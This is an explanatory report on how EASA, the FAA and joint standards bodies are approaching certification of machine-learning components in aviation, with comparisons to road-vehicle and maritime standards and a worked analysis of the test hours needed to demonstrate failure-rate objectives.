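The proposed rules come from the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, a general law on AI that took effect in 2024. Article 108 brings the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation law, and EASA has to turn them into aviation requirements. EASA's terms of reference for that work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, make Issue 2 the starting point. EASA published NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. The comment period closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb reported that EASA had not yet responded. A second proposal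 will connect the general requirements to the existing rules for particular fields, such as airworthiness and air traffic management.

The proposal seems to relax the limit on assurance levels. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a website about drone regulation, the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that continue to learn in service, and grades the rest from AL2 to AL6. On the existing scale for air-traffic software, AL1 corresponds to level A, AL2 to level B and AL3 to level C. If the proposal uses the same scale, it still excludes level A but allows level B. The article's example, an automated taxiing system similar to the sign detector, would need AL3, rigorous testing and a fallback procedure.

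The part of the AI Act that the proposal implements requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists technical robustness among the proposal's main elements.

EASA released the draft of Issue 3 on 3 June 2026, and consultation ended on 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to level 3 systems and to other techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicitly stated knowledge (EASA, 2026). It is unclear from EASA's announcement whether levels A and B will still be excluded, but robustness is still part of the agency's approach. In a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) counted robustness testing as part of AI assurance and suggested asking applicants whether their evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases.

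According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, a new idea in the draft could lower the required assurance level by one for systems that demonstrably make operations safer overall. An EASA board would decide each case, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions. Level D has about half as many objectives as level C under DO-178B, so a reduction can remove a lot of the required evidence. A system that is beneficial on average can still fail badly when its camera freezes, so the board would need to assess faults separately from the average benefit.

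The draft also has developers show that each output arose within the design domain, the conditions they had declared the system could handle, instead of tracing the output to a written requirement. The frozen frame of a clear taxiway would pass this check.

### The delayed joint standard

Aviation authorities usually rely on industry standards for technical detail. Both EASA and the FAA accept DO-178C, for example, so a developer can prepare one set of software evidence for both. ED-324/ARP6983 is meant to do the same for machine learning. EUROCAE, a European standards body, and its American counterpart SAE International set up a joint committee in 2019. The first ballot at SAE produced about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. By late October 2026, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*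 page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. EASA was concerned that the standard might not be ready in time to support its rules.

The first edition covers only models that stop learning before they enter service, and only up to level C. The draft uses the same W-shaped process as EASA's guidance. Conventional development follows a V, with requirements on the way down and verification on the way up, and the draft adds a second V for data, training and checks on the model.

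SAE International and EUROCAE explain that the draft treats sensors, data links and processors as hardware that fails at random. The fault tree therefore covers a dead camera but not a dirty lens, so the developers of the sign detector would have to include dirt in the design domain and test for it.

The committee left deliberate attacks out of the first edition. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Securing Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2024) had called it imperative to include cybersecurity from the start. The committee approved a subgroup on the subject in July 2025, and EUROCAE plans a separate report on security concerns. That report will assess the problem, but developers will still need other guidance on how to show that a learned component resists attack.

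### The FAA's approach

The FAA started with individual products. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety favours low-risk uses at first and relies on existing methods unless they are clearly inadequate. The roadmap limits initial approvals to "learned" systems, which do not change after approval, and excludes "learning" systems, which continue to adapt.

The best-known case is a function from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. A small neural network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation. The pilots decide whether to follow the advice, so the function needs only level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its design domain, the training data and process, and the test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed in an issue paper on what evidence would satisfy the rules.

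In meetings with industry, the FAA has also described six characteristics of a trained model for which it expects requirements and evidence: precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity and data completeness. Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input is disturbed. In the invented sign classifier, the two weights give the sensitivity for any input. In a deep network, the sensitivity around one ordinary image poorly predicts how the output will change when the whole image turns black.

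The FAA covers the black image under "behaviour", which includes the model's output for inputs outside its design domain. The frozen frame of a clear taxiway falls under neither heading, so the safety assessment of the whole system has to cover it.

FAA-sponsored researchers are testing a more general way to organise the evidence, based on three "overarching properties". *Intent* means the developers' written description of the product's behaviour correctly and completely captures what people want. *Correctness* means the product behaves as described under foreseeable operating conditions, including abnormal ones. *Innocuity* means anything in the product that the description doesn't cover has no unacceptable effect. Paul, Prince and colleagues apply the approach to an AI system that helps align an aircraft with the runway, and build the safety case from arguments with stated premises.

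For the sign detector, a complete statement of intent would include what should happen when the camera freezes, and correctness would require evidence that this happens. Innocuity is the hardest of the three to show. In conventional software, it concerns identifiable extra code that a reviewer can inspect. A network's confident answer to random noise is also unrequested behaviour, but no separate part of the network produces it.

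### Why the authorities differ

EASA began with general requirements because it has a legal deadline to meet and many future applicants to inform. The FAA has no AI Act to implement and can learn from a few simple products before it generalises. A speaker quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* described EASA's approach as trying to regulate every possibility in advance and the FAA's as building on concrete examples.

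The FAA and EASA also emphasise different evidence. The FAA's main concern about ED-324 is that it concentrates on the development process rather than the finished model. EASA asks for tests of the finished model as well, so the labels "top-down" and "bottom-up" overstate the difference. Both want to begin with less critical functions and models that no longer learn.

A manufacturer that sells in both markets may still have to do much of the work twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, warn that this could make some products uneconomic. They recommend joint pilot projects and wider use of the agreement under which the EU and the United States recognise each other's findings.

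### Approvals so far

The agreement on the cruising-altitude function settled what evidence would count toward approval but did not approve a finished product. No regulator appears to have certified a learned airborne system for a safety-critical function yet, although several announcements have suggested approval was close.

The leading candidate has been PilotEye, which uses cameras to detect other aircraft and alert the pilot. Its developer, Daedalean, is seeking level C approval from the FAA and EASA together. AIN (2025) reported in June that the regulators had completed two of four audits and that certification was likely by the end of the year. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, found in October that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI product for civil aviation. EASA's AI programme manager later mentioned early 2026 for a traffic detection system, according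 to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected a runway overrun alert to come first.

In September 2026, EASA gave other regulators a list of its recent AI work, which contained papers, proposals and research projects but no approved system. This is only weak evidence that EASA has approved none, since a small approval might have been left off the list. But the repeated delays suggest that even level C, for a system that advises a pilot, is hard to reach.

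### Road vehicles and ships

Several automotive standards address different kinds of bad input. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken camera. ISO 21448 deals with hazards caused by a function's limitations rather than by a malfunction, as when low sun dazzles a working camera. Developers look for such *triggering conditions*, test the ones they know about and search for scenarios nobody has thought of. A dirty lens, which neither of the two budgets covers in an aircraft, clearly belongs under ISO 21448.

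ISO/PAS 8800 applies both ideas to AI. According to BSI, the British standards body, it addresses inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI elements. It also covers AI outside the vehicle that can affect safety, such as roadside equipment that detects objects, and so includes wrong detections the vehicle receives from elsewhere.

All of these standards are voluntary. Binding vehicle rules in many countries come from a United Nations forum, where Britain and Germany proposed a working group on AI in March 2025. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a document from the group lists lack of robustness, data poisoning, insufficient test coverage and limited failure detection among the risks. In May 2026 the group received a *Proposal for "Challenges of AI Implementation"* (2026), which recommends requirements for datasets, test criteria and checks throughout a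 vehicle's life. Because these are recommendations, the road sector is no more obliged than aviation to solve the problem, though it has described it more completely.

EU law treats ships much as it treats aircraft. According to the Council of the EU, under Article 105 of the AI Act the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it sets technical and testing standards for marine equipment. Shipping, like aviation, therefore depends on detailed standards to turn a general requirement for robustness into pass-or-fail tests for navigation systems.

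### Process evidence and the limits of testing

The FAA's concern about ED-324 points to a real weakness. A team can document its data, review every training run and pass every audit, and still produce a detector that reads a black frame as a clear taxiway. Testing the finished detector on a black frame would immediately reveal the problem, whereas the records would reveal it only if a requirement mentioned black frames.

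Defenders of process evidence reply that testing cannot support the lowest failure rates. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it survives a test of T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). A test is convincing only if a system that misses its objective would probably have failed it. For 95 per cent confidence, e^(−λT) must be no more than 0.05, which gives

T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

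For a failure rate of one in a billion hours, T is 3 billion hours. At 99 per cent confidence, ln(100) replaces ln(20), and T becomes the 4.6 billion hours that IEC 61508 requires. The table applies the 95 per cent formula to each severity grade.

| Severity | Objective per hour | Hours without a failure | Time with 100 copies running continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 30 hours |
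| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | About 4 months |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 34 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

One failure during the test for the strictest objective would raise the required test time from 3 billion to about 4.7 billion hours. A shorter test gives little protection. A system that fails once in 10 million hours, 100 times too often for a catastrophic condition, would pass a million-hour test 90 per cent of the time.

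Testing is practical up to the major grade, which corresponds to level C, but not at the hazardous grade, which corresponds to level B. EASA cited a lack of experience and accepted methods to justify its limit, but the arithmetic supports the same limit.

Developers also cannot test conventional software for long enough to demonstrate the reliability that level A requires, yet aviation has approved such software at that level for decades. Developers make up for the missing test hours by tracing requirements to code, but they cannot trace requirements to a neural network's weights. The case for relying on process evidence is therefore weakest for learned components at levels A and B, where testing cannot replace that evidence either.

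Simulation shortens the calendar time. A thousand computers, each running 100 times faster than real time, would complete 3 billion hours in about three and a half years. But the result applies only to the conditions simulated. If the simulator's designers omitted a sensor fault that occurs once in 10 million hours and always causes a failure, the real failure rate would be at least 100 times the objective, however long the simulation ran.

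Developers need much less testing for faults they know about and can cause deliberately. Suppose a camera freezes once in 100,000 hours, and every freeze that the monitor misses leads to a hazardous condition. To meet an objective of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the monitor may miss at most one freeze in 100. If it catches 300 realistic and independent freezes in a row, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it meets this limit, without the 30 million hours of testing they would otherwise need. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) points developers towards conventional safety monitors that limit what the whole system can do, and engineers can test those monitors with deliberate faults.

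Qantas Flight 72 shows how a fault can escape both the development process and testing. The development process had not led the designers to fully consider data spikes like those on that flight, so they had no reason to inject them in a test. The problem was also so rare that a million hours of ordinary testing would have had less than a 4 per cent chance of finding it.

Such faults may be discovered only in service. The draft of Issue 3 would let applicants collect data in "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real flights. If 1,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year with the system running, a year without a failure would support a failure rate of one in a million hours. Supporting a rate of one in 10 million would take ten such years. If the developers retrained the network in the meantime, they would also have to show that the earlier hours still applied to the new version.
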